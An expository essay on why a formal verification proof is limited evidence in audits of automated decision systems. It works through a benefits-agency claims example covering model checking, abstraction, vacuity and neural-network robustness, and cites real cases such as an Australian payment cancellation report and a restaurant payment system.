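# Limits of formal verification as evidence in audits of automated decision systems

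## From a proof to a claim about a deployed system

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a model of a system has a stated property in every case the model allows. Its established uses include checking circuits, communication protocols and device drivers, and large organisations already used it routinely when *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009) reviewed 28 years of work. A developer can also offer such a proof to an auditor or regulator as evidence that software that makes decisions about people is safe or fair.

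An auditor assesses the system in use, including the software, the staff around it, the records it reads and the people whose money or safety depends on it, whereas a proof concerns a mathematical object. An argument from the proof to a conclusion about the system therefore needs premises that somebody must check by other means. *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) states that "nothing in the real world can have the certainty of mathematical truth" and warns of manufacturers who advertise a critical system as reliable because it has been verified.

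### Automated decision systems and audits

An automated decision system is software that makes or largely determines decisions that affect people. It may follow written rules, apply a learned model (a program fitted to past data) or combine the two. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers a similar range, from deterministic rules to neural networks, and includes cases in which an officer makes the final decision after reading a score from the system. It excludes software that only applies a criterion already fixed in law, such as a minimum age of 18. The definition used here includes such software because a minimum-age check still determines who gets paid.

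This section also covers systems that control machines. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) call a system autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without human supervision, and ask how a regulator could certify an unmanned aircraft for civilian airspace.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually against standards, regulations or ethical guidelines. An organisation's own staff carry out internal audits, whose results outsiders rarely see, while independent third parties carry out external audits. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) treats auditing as a way for organisations to validate claims about their systems, and describes the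 auditor as assessing an entity's present or past behaviour. A verifier examines only a description of such behaviour.

### The benefits agency

Suppose a benefits agency buys a system to process claims. The system scores each claim, pays most immediately, flags some for a human reviewer, and may suspend payment. The vendor tells the agency that the system is "formally verified" and that no household loses payment without human review. The second statement is the safety claim, a statement in ordinary language about the system in use that the vendor asks others to accept.

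A verifier can only check a formal model of the agency, which someone has to write first. A common kind of model is the transition system, which consists of a finite set of states, arrows for the possible steps between them, and labels that record which basic facts are true in each state. Six states are enough to model a single claim.

```
Received ---> Scored ----------------> Paid
                |                       ^
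                v                       |
             Flagged ---> Reviewed -----+
                              |
                              v
                          Suspended
```

Paid and Suspended each also have an arrow back to themselves, because the standard definition requires every state to have at least one outgoing arrow. A run is any path that starts in Received and follows the arrows. Reviewed has the label *reviewed*, and Suspended has the label *suspended*.

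Next comes the property, the exact statement to prove or refute. In words: the system does not suspend payment before an officer has reviewed the claim. Verifiers write such statements in temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events, with operators such as G (always), F (at some time) and U (until). This one has a standard entry in Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a catalogue of reusable formulas, under the name "precedence":

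P: ¬suspended W reviewed

The sign ¬ means "not", and W is the "weak until". The formula is true of a run if *suspended* stays false until *reviewed* is true, or stays false forever if *reviewed* never becomes true. The weak form is necessary because the system pays most claims without review, and the ordinary U would require a review of every claim.

P fits a model that follows one claim. In a model that followed a household for years, a single review in January would satisfy the formula for good and leave every later suspension unconstrained. The catalogue has a scoped version for that situation, which renews the requirement each time a claim opens and lifts it when the claim closes:

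G((opened ∧ ¬closed) → (¬suspended W (reviewed ∨ closed)))

### How a model checker explores the states

Until the 1980s, verifiers mostly wrote their proofs by hand, which was tedious and did not scale to large programs. Clarke and Emerson in the United States, and Sifakis with Queille in France, replaced the handwork with model checking, in which an algorithm searches all the states of a model. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes model checking as a graph search for a path that violates the specification.

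A reader can do the search for the six-state model on paper. The checker looks for a run that reaches Suspended before Reviewed. It starts in Received, which leads only to Scored. A run can go from Scored to either Paid or Flagged. Paid leads only back to itself, so that branch contains no violation. Flagged leads only to Reviewed, where the run meets the formula's condition, so the checker drops that branch too. No branches are left, and the checker reports that P holds.

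Office procedures often contain further rules, such as one that stops payment automatically once a flagged file has waited 30 days. Adding this rule gives the model a seventh state, Overdue, with an arrow in from Flagged and an arrow out to Suspended. The search now finds a violation: Received, Scored, Flagged, Overdue, Suspended. Such a run is called a counterexample, and the checker prints it step by step so that an engineer can see what went wrong. Clarke considers the value of this feature impossible to overestimate and notes that some people use model checking only for this.

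The algorithm that Clarke and Emerson proposed can also work backwards, by computing the set of states from which a violation is possible. An equivalence that Specification Patterns lists for weak until makes this precise: P fails if some run can go without a review up to and including a moment of suspension. The set Z of states where such a run can begin is the smallest solution of

Z = (suspended ∧ ¬reviewed) ∨ (¬reviewed ∧ EX Z)

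where EX Z is true in any state with an arrow into Z. The calculation starts from the empty set and applies the right-hand side again and again. In the seven-state model the first round yields Suspended, the next four add Overdue, Flagged, Scored and Received in turn, and a sixth adds nothing. The starting state is in Z, so P fails. Without Overdue, the only other state with an arrow into Suspended is Reviewed, which the equation shuts out. Z then stops growing at one member, and P holds.

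Real models are far larger. If ten claims are in progress at once, each in any of seven states, there are 7¹⁰ combinations, about 282 million. Researchers call this growth state explosion. According to Clarke and colleagues, listing states one by one may be adequate for up to about a million states, while compact encodings have handled more than 10¹²⁰ in some cases. Verifiers also use abstraction, which simplifies the model by dropping or merging details.

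A model checker examines every case that a model allows, whereas a test runs the installed system on a sample of cases. Suppose that the 30-day rule affects one claim in 50,000, and the agency tests the system on 10,000 claims drawn at random. The chance that the sample contains no affected claim is (1 − 1/50,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent, so the test would probably miss the fault. A model checker finds the fault however rare it is, provided that the model includes the rule. If the model omits the rule, the checker will miss the fault, but a test that happened to include an affected claim would still show the installed software stopping the payment.

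### What a verification result states

The vendor could answer the counterexample by removing the 30-day rule. Suppose that it keeps the rule and assumes instead that an officer reviews every flagged file in time. The checker then disregards any run that passes through Overdue, finds no other violation, and reports a proof of

G ¬overdue → (¬suspended W reviewed)

The left-hand side is an assumption, which the proof relies on but does not establish. The exact result is that the formal model M satisfies the property P under the assumptions A. Here M is the seven-state model, P is the precedence formula, and A includes the condition that officers review every flagged file within 30 days. There are usually more assumptions in A than its author first thinks of. M follows a single claim, so the vendor also relies on each household having only one claim open at a time. Otherwise, an officer's review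 of one claim might count towards the suspension of another. The vendor's sentence to the agency omits M and A and replaces P with everyday words.

Results about learned models have the same parts in a different notation. If the scoring step is a neural network, the verifier treats it as a function f from the entries on a claim form to an output. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the usual form of a property as

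x ∈ D_in ⟹ f(x) ∈ D_out

meaning that whenever the input lies in one set, the output lies in another. The best-known instance is robustness: around a given input c, no change of size ε or less alters the class that the network assigns. For the agency this could mean that moving the declared amounts on a particular claim by a few coins never changes whether the system flags it. The assumption sits in D_in. A claim outside that set may get any score at all without contradicting the proof.

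Whether to believe a verifier's report depends first on the verifier. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds of the formal model M, and complete if it can prove every property that holds of M. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) treats soundness and completeness as the most important way to classify verification algorithms where safety is at stake. Many verifiers for neural networks give up completeness. *FAME* (2026) explains that tools that compute outer bounds on a network's outputs can then fail to prove true properties. Suppose a claim is flagged at a score of 0.70, and the true scores for some group of claims never exceed 0.65. If the tool's bounds are loose and run up to 0.74, it cannot rule out a flag and returns "don't know", although no claim in the group would be flagged. An unsound verifier can report proofs of false statements, which is much worse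 in audit evidence. Even when a verifier is sound, its proofs establish only that the properties hold of M.

### The six premises

Engineers who have to defend a safety claim often present it as an assurance case, which connects the claim to its evidence through an explicit argument. According to *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024), confidence in the conclusion then depends on the validity of the inference and on confidence in the premises. The claim itself also needs limits. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) says it should identify, among other things, the system and model versions and the domain of operation, none of which the vendor's sentence includes.

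In one security example, a proof supports only a small part of such an argument. *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle* (2019) presents an assurance case for Tokeneer, a door-entry station that reads tokens and fingerprints. One requirement is that the latch opens only for a valid token with a matching fingerprint, or for a token with a valid authorisation certificate. The proof assistant Isabelle automatically proved a formal version of this requirement. The assurance case rests on three claims: that the formal model is a valid description of the station, that the formal requirement captures the informal one, and that the model satisfies the formal requirement. The theorem supports only the third claim. The other two "will usually have an informal process argument", and the paper does not develop them.

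An audit needs a longer list, with six premises, because whether the theorem applies to a household also depends on the tool, the installed software, the data and the passage of time.

| Premise | General form | In the benefits system |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | What holds of M holds of the design | The designed workflow has no route to suspension that the seven states omit |
| Property | P means what the safety claim means | "Not suspended before *reviewed*" amounts to "no household loses payment without human review" |
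| Tools | The verifier's verdict on M, P and A is right | The model checker has no bug that hides a violating run |
| Running system | The system in operation behaves as the design | The installed code, database and officers' screens follow the designed workflow |
| Assumed data | A holds in use | Officers review flagged files within 30 days, and no household has two open claims |
| Persistence | All of this is still so today | No update, new rule or staffing change has undone any of it since the check |

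If all six premises are true, the safety claim follows. The verifier reports that M satisfies P under A, and by the tools premise that report is correct. By the abstraction premise, the design also satisfies P under A, and by the running-system premise, so does the system in operation. Since A holds in use, the system satisfies P. By the property premise, this means the vendor's claim was true on the day of the check, and by the persistence premise, it is still true today. If any one premise is removed, the derivation stops at that step. The claim may still be true, perhaps because the agency's officers are careful, but the proof is no longer a reason to believe it.

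The proof establishes none of the six premises, because it covers only M, P and A. Suppose a contractor installs a script that suspends payments directly in the database overnight, so that households lose money over claims that no officer has opened. The proof does not change, and the verifier returns the same verdict when it is run again on the same files. Rerunning the verifier does not establish the tools premise either, because a faulty checker can give the same wrong answer twice on the same input.

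Further proofs can replace some of the assumptions behind a proof. *Igloo* (2020), a method for verifying distributed systems, lists the assumptions behind its guarantees, including that the modelled environment covers everything the real one can do, that a manual translation between two tools' languages is correct, and that the tools are sound. The paper points to a way of linking such proofs to a verified operating system, so that the operating system's correctness would no longer have to be assumed. The assumption about what attackers can do remains, and the paper states that formal proofs cannot eliminate it. Each added proof also depends on its own model, assumptions and tool.

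A property can remain true of a system after a change in the law makes the system's decisions unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) examines a largely automated Australian system that penalised job seekers for missed obligations. At the last stage, an officer judged whether the person had a reasonable excuse, and if the officer recorded none, the computer cancelled the payment at once. The law required cancellation at that point until April 2022, when an amendment changed "must" to "may", so that a decision-maker also had to consider whether cancellation suited the person's circumstances. The agencies changed neither the software nor the practice, and 964 people lost their payments before the department paused these cancellations in July 2024. The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful.

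If the Ombudsman's description of the process is accurate, a formula of the same form as P, "no cancellation before an officer has recorded a failure", would have held both before and after the amendment, so a proof of it would have been as valid in 2024 as in 2021. In 2021 that proof could have supported the claim that nobody lost a payment without the human decision the law required, but by 2024 the claim was false.

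## What an abstract model preserves and what it leaves out

The abstraction premise is that whatever holds of the formal model also holds of the design. Whether it does depends on how the model's runs compare with the real system's. A model over-approximates a system if it allows every real run and possibly others that never occur. It under-approximates the system if it allows only real runs, but not all of them. Many models do neither because they omit some real runs and add some impossible ones.

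An engineer modeling the benefits office's system can over-approximate or under-approximate it through ordinary decisions. An engineer who does not know the scoring rule may let every scored claim go to either Paid or Flagged, although the installed rule flags all claims above a certain amount. This model over-approximates the system because it adds runs in which a large claim goes straight to payment. A model that covers only housing claims under-approximates a system that also handles disability claims.

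### Which results carry over to the system

Clarke, Grumberg and Long, in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, built small abstract models directly from the text of a program, without ever constructing the full model, and used them to verify properties of the original. What justifies this is a relation called simulation. A model M simulates a system S if someone can pair the states of S with states of M so that three conditions hold:

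1. The starting state of S is paired with the starting state of M.
2. Paired states have the same labels, at least for the facts that the property mentions.
3. If s is paired with m, and S can step from s to s′, then M can step from m to some m′ that is paired with s′.

Take any run of S. The first condition gives a matching first state in M, and the third gives a matching state for every later step, so M has a run with the same labels in the same order. If P is true of every run of M, it is true of that one, and therefore of the run of S, because P depends only on the labels. The argument works for any property of the form "on all runs".

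A property of the form "some run exists" may hold in the abstract model M but not in the system S, because M may have runs that S lacks. Suppose an office suspends some claims until a document arrives and closes others for fraud, and an engineer merges the two into one Suspended state. Claims that lack a document can return to payment, so the merged state has an arrow to Paid. A checker will report that a way back to payment exists from Suspended, but a household whose claim was closed for fraud has none.

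With an under-approximation the directions reverse, since every run of the model is also a run of the system.

| Result | If the model over-approximates | If the model under-approximates |
|---|---|---|
| P holds on all runs | True of the system | True only of the runs in the model |
| A run violates P | Possibly a false alarm | A real fault |
| Some run with a given feature exists | Possibly an impossible run | True of the system |

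### False alarms and refinement

Interval arithmetic shows how an over-approximation produces false alarms. It replaces each number in a calculation with a range that contains it, and subtracts ranges by the rule

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

If x lies in [0, 1], interval subtraction gives [−1, 1] for x − x, although the true answer is always 0. It treats the two occurrences of x as independent, so it allows for 1 − 0 and 0 − 1, which never happen.

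A neural network can produce the same effect when one input reaches the output along two paths that cancel. Suppose a claim's score is 0.65 + 0.09x − 0.09x, with x in [0, 1], and the system flags claims at 0.70. The score is always 0.65, but interval arithmetic yields [0.56, 0.74], so the tool cannot rule out a flag.

Refinement tightens the over-approximation until the false alarm disappears. Here the tool can split the range of x in half and bound each half separately. For x in [0, 0.5] the bounds become [0.605, 0.695], and they are the same for the other half. Both upper bounds are below 0.70, which proves that the system never flags such a claim. Splitting x − x itself into n equal pieces gives bounds of ±1/n, which shrink towards 0 but never reach it. A tool that tracks the formula instead of the range can cancel the two terms and get the exact answer without splitting.

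For transition systems, the counterexample can guide the refinement. The tool checks whether any run of the detailed system matches the counterexample. If one does, the fault is real. If none does, the tool looks for the merged state that allowed the false counterexample, splits it, and checks again. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* describes such a method, which builds its first abstraction automatically from the conditions in the program. The paper reports experiments that included a Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 latches and 10,000 lines of code.

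### A timeout that the model omits

The six-state model of the benefits office has no clock. In the office, flagged files wait for review, so the detailed design has 31 versions of the state Flagged, one for each day from day 0 to day 30. Each night, an unreviewed file moves to the next day's version. After day 30 it becomes overdue, and the computer suspends the payment.

P concerns only the order of review and suspension, so an engineer could reasonably think the number of days is irrelevant and draw a single Flagged state whose only arrow leads to Reviewed. The checker would then prove P for this model, even though the system's automatic suspension needs no review.

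The conditions for simulation show where the model went wrong. Pair all 31 versions of Flagged with the single state. The detailed design can step from day 30 to Overdue, but the model has no matching arrow, so the third condition fails. To merge states safely, the engineer has to keep an arrow wherever any of the original states had one. For the part of the model after scoring, that gives:

```
              +--+
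              |  v
Scored ---> Flagged ---> Reviewed ---> Suspended
               |                           ^
               +-------> Overdue ----------+
```

This model differs from the seven-state model only in the loop on Flagged, which stands for another night of waiting. Neither model has a clock, but this one still contains the counterexample that the checker found before, which takes 34 steps in the detailed design, 30 of them nights. The engineer could safely leave out the day count, but not the arrow. The loop makes no difference to P, because a file that waits forever never reaches Suspended, but it would matter for a claim that every file eventually gets a decision.

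The model without a clock also raises false alarms. Suppose the office sends every household with an unreviewed file a warning letter on day 20, and the vendor wants to prove that no automatic suspension comes before the letter. The model records whether the letter has gone out but not the day, so it allows a file to become overdue on its first night, before any letter. The checker reports a violation, but replaying the violation on the detailed design shows that it is impossible, since a file must pass day 20 to reach day 30. The vendor can fix this by also recording whether the file has reached day 20. The step that marks a file as having reached day 20 also sends the letter, and only marked files can become overdue. The proof then succeeds, and the model still needs far fewer states than one with a full calendar.

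### Bounded proofs

A bounded check covers only runs up to a set number of steps, or inputs up to a set size. If the vendor checks the detailed benefits design for runs of up to 30 steps, the checker reports no violation, because the automatic suspension happens at step 34. Reporting "no violation found" without the bound would mislead the agency.

Some bounds are large enough to make the proof complete. In the detailed design, every run reaches Paid or Suspended within 34 steps and stays there, so a check to that depth determines whether P holds for runs of any length. Unless someone has shown that longer runs or larger inputs add nothing new, a bounded proof is an under-approximation and doesn't establish what happens beyond the bound.

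Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports bounded proofs on a scale that would once have taken experts years. Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem used Anthropic's AI model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests. These are small programs that feed a library many generated inputs and check for crashes. Anthropic expressed the expected outcomes of the existing tests as formal properties of the compiled programs. Claude then wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq checked them.

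EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that the compiled program for each of 239 test entry points exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The formal model treats each program as a single-threaded, self-contained file that runs with a fixed amount of memory on a RISC-V processor under a modelled version of Linux. The proofs apply only to these entry points and conditions, and do not show that the libraries have no other bugs.

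Within those limits, the proofs establish much more than the tests do. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so testing can cover only a negligible share of them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Claude also wrote patches for bugs it found, so some of the proofs apply to repaired code, and systems that use an older version of the library may still have the bug.

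An agency whose claims software uses one of these libraries would have to compare its own use with the proof. The libraries average fewer than two proved entry points each, and each entry point exercises the library in the way the test's author chose. The agency's software may call other functions or call the same ones in a different order, read a nightly file of 90 MB, or run several threads at once. It probably also runs on a different processor. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that the x86 instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V but much more common in deployed systems. Even if all these conditions matched, the software could still suspend the wrong household without ever crashing.

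### A payment system modelled from its code

In one real case, involving a restaurant's card payments, the findings depended on what the model included. In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) examined the system he had built for his own restaurant in Washington State. The system has to keep the register, the card terminal and a payment company called Finix in sync. The register cannot communicate with the terminal directly, so it checks with Finix every two seconds for the result. If the three get out of sync, the restaurant can lose a charge or a customer can pay twice.

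One part of the formal model describes how the register's software responds to each event, and the other describes everything around it, including customers, staff and Finix. Both parts include references to the lines of code they represent. The real system cancels a payment after 180 seconds, but the model has no clock. It merges this timeout with a cancellation by staff, because the software issues the same command in both cases. Merging them keeps the step that the benefits model lost, but it also means the model cannot show whether the timeout ever takes effect. Dubray lists that property as unchecked.

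The basic model allows for lost messages, late replies, repeated requests and customers who tap their card just as staff cancel. The checker explored every state and found no violation of the properties it checked, including that no successful charge goes missing. Dubray then added five other events one at a time, such as a failed database write or an approval for only part of the bill, and each produced a violation.

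The most serious violation can happen even when all the equipment works. A staff member cancels a sale while the charge request is still on its way to Finix. The cancellation has no effect because Finix has not yet received the request. The request then arrives, and the customer can still tap a card. If the customer does, Finix takes the money while the register lists the sale as cancelled, and no later check detects the charge. The software allows staff to cancel at that moment, but the basic model left this out, so the proof that no charge goes missing succeeded.

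Dubray found seven gaps in all and reproduced three by running the unmodified software against a program that imitates Finix. In two of these runs, the software recorded a $16.80 charge for a $21.80 order and marked the order as paid.

Several findings depended on how Finix behaves, which cannot be determined from the restaurant's code. Finix's documentation confirms that merchants can allow approvals for part of a bill, so that gap is a real risk for merchants who turn that setting on. The documentation does not state whether a cancellation stops a request that is still on its way. Dubray made the cautious assumption that it does not, which keeps the dangerous run in the model. If Finix does block such requests, the most serious gap is a false alarm. The emulator cannot settle this because it rests on the same assumptions as the code.

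A test against Finix's own test server changed one of the seven findings. Dubray created a charge and sent the same request again. Finix rejected the duplicate, as expected, but its reply put the existing charge's identifier inside a link, while the restaurant's software looks for it in a separate field. The software therefore doesn't recognise that the request was a duplicate and never starts the recovery procedure for that case. One of the gaps was in that procedure, so that gap cannot occur with the version of Finix's interface that the restaurant uses.

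The same test exposed behaviour that the audit had missed. A completed payment can remain "in verification" when the software should record it immediately, and a last-resort cancellation can interrupt an unrelated payment on the terminal. At this point the model included a run that Finix never causes and omitted one that it does, so it neither over-approximated nor under-approximated the real system. Dubray traces the error to a misunderstanding built into both the emulator and the software, which came from the same source. Claude models had also written the payment code, the formal models and the repair, so agreement among these was weak evidence about Finix.

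The first model also followed only one attempt to pay, so it could not contain a double charge. Dubray built a second model with two attempts, which did produce a double charge. In that model, the register wrongly reports a decline although the customer's tap goes through, staff try again, and the second charge also succeeds. After Dubray had drafted a repair, the two-attempt model showed that a double charge could also occur through orders taken at the counter, which lacked a safeguard that the other route had. A second repair added that safeguard. The resulting proof still assumes that staff retry only orders that are visibly unpaid, and double charges return without that assumption.

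### Showing that a model includes every real behaviour

If a model is a sound over-approximation, it contains every real run of the system, so a proof about all the model's runs also holds for the system. A developer may use this argument to defend the abstraction, but someone still has to show that the model contains every real run. The engineer who drew the six-state model may have believed that it over-approximated the office, but the checker would return the same proof even if that belief were false.

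The word "sound" can mislead readers because a sound verifier's guarantee covers only the formal model it receives. The verifier may over-approximate that model, as interval arithmetic does when its ranges contain every output of a scoring function. The guarantee does not show that this function matches the one in the design, or that the design has no other way to trigger a suspension.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, a blog post from the verification company Runtime Verification, argue that the connection between a formal model and the program it describes needs its own justification, especially when an AI model writes the formal model. They cite tests by the SysMoBench team, which asked AI models to describe real distributed systems in a formal language. Across leading AI models, the results scored nearly 100 per cent for correct syntax but only about 46 per cent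 for agreement with the code. When asked to model a program called Etcd, Claude essentially reproduced a textbook description of the algorithm that Etcd implements. That description passed every check but had little to do with the program itself.

Instead of writing a model by hand, developers can derive it mechanically from the code or verify the compiled program directly. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) proved security properties of the unmodified machine code of the messaging protocol Signal. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of what the processor's instructions do. Working on the machine code removes the risk of mistranslating the program, but the description of the processor is still a model.

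Tests can supply weaker evidence of the same kind. In *Formalizing CPython* (2026), Andrews and Zhang had AI agents copy functions from the main Python interpreter into a formal language line by line. The agents compared each copy with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had also passed review by a second agent, and the accepted work covered 16 per cent of the interpreter. Dubray made a similar comparison for the register's software, and the model reproduced all 101 recorded steps. He had no equivalent check for his model of Finix, where the error turned up.

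The benefits office has the same weak point, because much of what can happen to a claim lies outside the vendor's program. If the 30-day rule is in a separate nightly job, even a perfect translation of the program will omit it. An auditor could look for these omissions by replaying the records of finished claims through the model. Any recorded step without a matching arrow proves that the model is not an over-approximation. If the rule affects one claim in 50,000, independently of the others, the chance that 300,000 records contain no example is about 0.25 per cent. But the replay cannot reveal a rule that took effect last week and has not yet affected anyone.

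The vendor could also write the model so that anything outside the program can happen at any time, including another program changing the payment database. Such a model is much more likely to include every real behaviour, but P then fails because the other program can suspend a payment that no officer has reviewed. To recover the proof, the vendor must assume that no other program can write to the payment records. The auditor can test that assumption by checking who and what has permission to change the database.

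## Whether the proved property matches the safety claim

The property premise is that the proved property P means the same thing as the safety claim. Even if the model contains every real behaviour and a flawless checker proves P of it, the vendor's safety claim to the agency can still be false if P means something different.

A property supports a safety claim if every run that satisfies the property also satisfies the safety claim. The property can be stronger than the safety claim. For example, a proof that officers review every claim for payment, including those the system would otherwise pay at once, would still support the vendor's safety claim. A property is too weak if it follows from the safety claim but does not imply it, so it rules out some harmful runs but allows others. It is wrong if neither implies the other. A property can also be vacuous, meaning it holds in the model for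 a trivial reason, usually that the events it covers never happen there.

### A wrong, a weak and a vacuous property

Suppose the vendor's engineer finds a table of review records in the payment database and writes the property as "a review record exists before suspension". This property is wrong because it checks for a record rather than a review by an officer. The payment software requires a record before it suspends a claim, so the nightly job that enforces the 30-day rule may create one, with "system" in the field for the officer's name. The property is then true even though no officer has opened the file. It can also be false when the safety claim is true, if an officer reviews a file but forgets to record it.

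*Empty Intersection* (Jeon, 2026) describes a production system whose built-in checks had a similar fault. One check passed based on 24 values, all of which the system itself had written. Another passed after reading 8 records, none of which were among the 45 newly produced records that needed checking. When Jeon restricted both checks to observed values, neither had any input left, and both results changed from "pass" to "undetermined". These were ordinary software checks, but a proof about review records would have the same defect.

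If *reviewed* does mean that an officer has examined the file, P is no longer wrong, but it is still too weak, because a household can lose its payment without ever reaching Suspended. If a flagged file waits forever, the household gets nothing and P remains true. P also remains true if the system cuts the payment to one cent or never processes any claim.

To deal with the waiting files, the vendor might add a second property, "every flagged claim is reviewed":

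G(flagged → F reviewed)

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the engineer enters the threshold as 70 instead of 0.70. No claim in the model can reach Flagged, so every claim goes to Paid, and the checker proves the formula. It also proves P, because nothing is ever suspended. Both results are correct, but neither is evidence that officers review files.

### Vacuity checks

*LASA* (2025), a paper on hardware security, gives the standard definition: a system satisfies a formula vacuously if the formula is true of it and some part of the formula has no effect on the result. A tool can look for such a part by replacing it with something stricter and checking again. In the formula above, it can replace "F reviewed" with "false". A conditional with a false right-hand side is true only when the left-hand side is false too, so the new formula amounts to

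G ¬flagged

*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) tests for empty proofs of if-then properties by asserting that the "if" condition never occurs. For a property about flagged claims, the assertion is that the system never flags a claim. If the checker proves this, the model contains no flagged claims, and the original proof was empty because the property never applied. Otherwise, the counterexample is a run in which the system flags a claim, and an engineer can examine it to see how the property applies.

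The same replacement works for P, which becomes G ¬suspended when "false" replaces *reviewed*. This formula fails in the six-state model because the run Received, Scored, Flagged, Reviewed, Suspended violates it, so P is not vacuous there. In the model with the mistyped threshold, the checker proves G ¬suspended, which should alert the engineer that P is vacuous.

Vacuous proofs are common in practice. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) cites a report from hardware verification at IBM, where typically 20 per cent of formulas were trivially valid in the first runs, always because of a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers now routinely check for vacuity after a proof. This check also takes little compute, as *LASA* bounds its time at that of an ordinary check multiplied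 by the length of the formula.

A vacuity check would not catch the automatic review record, because that model contains suspensions and the formula constrains when they happen. The check would also not reveal that P does not cover reduced payments, because it tests only the parts of the formula.

### Local robustness

For many learned models, nobody can write down which output is correct for each input. As Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification of the learned model*, put it, the design of such a system determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Much of the research has therefore concentrated on robustness around a single input c, or local robustness, which needs no definition of a correct output. In symbols, every input x must satisfy

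‖x − c‖ ≤ ε ⟹ class(f(x)) = class(f(c))

The double bars measure the size of a change, for example the largest change to any single entry on a claim form.

The vendor could prove this for 1,000 past claims, but that would establish little about other claims. A second scoring function, g, could agree with f within distance ε of each of the 1,000 claims and flag everything else. All 1,000 theorems would also be true of g, so they cannot rule out that the installed system behaves like g.

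The neighbourhoods also cover very little of the space of possible forms. If a form has 20 entries, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and ε is 0.01, each neighbourhood is a cube with sides of at most 0.02. It fills at most 0.02²⁰ of the space, or about 10⁻³⁴, and a thousand of them fill at most about 10⁻³¹. Real claims cluster, so a future claim is much more likely to fall inside a neighbourhood than these figures suggest, but the proofs do not establish how likely.

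Proving robustness around every possible input would not help either. If the entries can take any value in their range, any claim can be changed into any other in steps no larger than ε. If the system were robust everywhere, no step would change the class, so every claim would get the same one. A classifier that distinguishes between claims therefore cannot be robust next to the boundary between classes.

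A network can be proved robust and still be unsafe. For example, a network that flags every household is robust for any ε. If the network misclassifies c, the theorem guarantees that it also misclassifies c's near neighbours in the same way whenever they should get the same class as c. Sometimes near neighbours should get different classes. If entitlement ends at a monthly income of 1,500 euros, a system that decides entitlement should treat incomes of 1,499.99 and 1,500.01 euros differently, so a proof that it treats them the same shows that it breaks the law in one of the two cases.

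Khlaaf and Ryan reached a similar conclusion in their guidance for autonomous vehicles. They object that meaningful regions and changes are hard to define, that the neighbourhoods in use are arbitrary, and that nobody can list all future inputs. They find it unclear what safety claim such an analysis could support. They also describe the research as in its infancy. Verifiers have improved since then, but a faster verifier would not remove any of these objections.

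Khlaaf and Ryan see more promise in requirements that cover a whole region of inputs, for systems whose behaviour can be stated mathematically. The agency might require that no claim with a declared income below 800 euros and an unchanged address scores 0.70 or more. A proof of that would cover every such claim, including ones nobody has submitted yet. But they doubt that anyone can write such a requirement for a vehicle's perception system, and "this claim deserves an officer's attention" is about as hard to formalise as "this is a pedestrian". Group fairness properties, which compare how often a system flags different groups, can be written as formulas but also need a description of the population.

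### From statute to code

When a system follows written rules, the specification often already exists as a law and only has to be translated. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language for this purpose. The programmer places each piece of code beside the paragraph of law it implements, so that a lawyer can compare the two.

The programming language Catala follows the usual order of a statute, in which a general rule comes first and exceptions come later. For example, section 121 of the US tax code exempts profit from the sale of a home. One paragraph limits the exemption to $250,000, the next raises the limit to $500,000 for certain married couples, and another withdraws the exemption if the taxpayer already used it for a different sale in the past two years. In Catala, a programmer writes the general rule once and attaches the exceptions to it. If an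 exception applies, its value replaces the general one. If two apply and neither has priority, the program reports a conflict and identifies both definitions.

Merigoux and colleagues also translated the whole calculation of French family benefits, which is governed by 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. Their version matched the state's official simulator on their test cases. The simulator did not cover children in the custody of social services, so they read its public source code. The code applied an income cap to single-child families in overseas territories, although the law exempts those families. OpenFisca, the project that maintains the code, corrected the error after they reported it. Their test cases had presumably not included such a family, and they found the error only because they had worked through the law article by article and compared it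 with the code.

A formal description of an existing program is a less reliable standard than the statute it implements. The French income tax system ran on 80,000 lines of code in an in-house language from 1990. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* reconstructed the exact meaning of that code and validated the result against the tax authority's private tests. A proof that new software matches this reconstruction would be useful when replacing the old system, but the new software would repeat any misreading of the statute in the old code.

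Formalising a law cannot always determine what it requires. Section 121 requires two years of ownership and use, but Catala counts durations in days, so the programmer must decide how many days make two years. If the program requires 731 days, someone who lived in the house for exactly two calendar years without a 29 February misses the exemption by a day.

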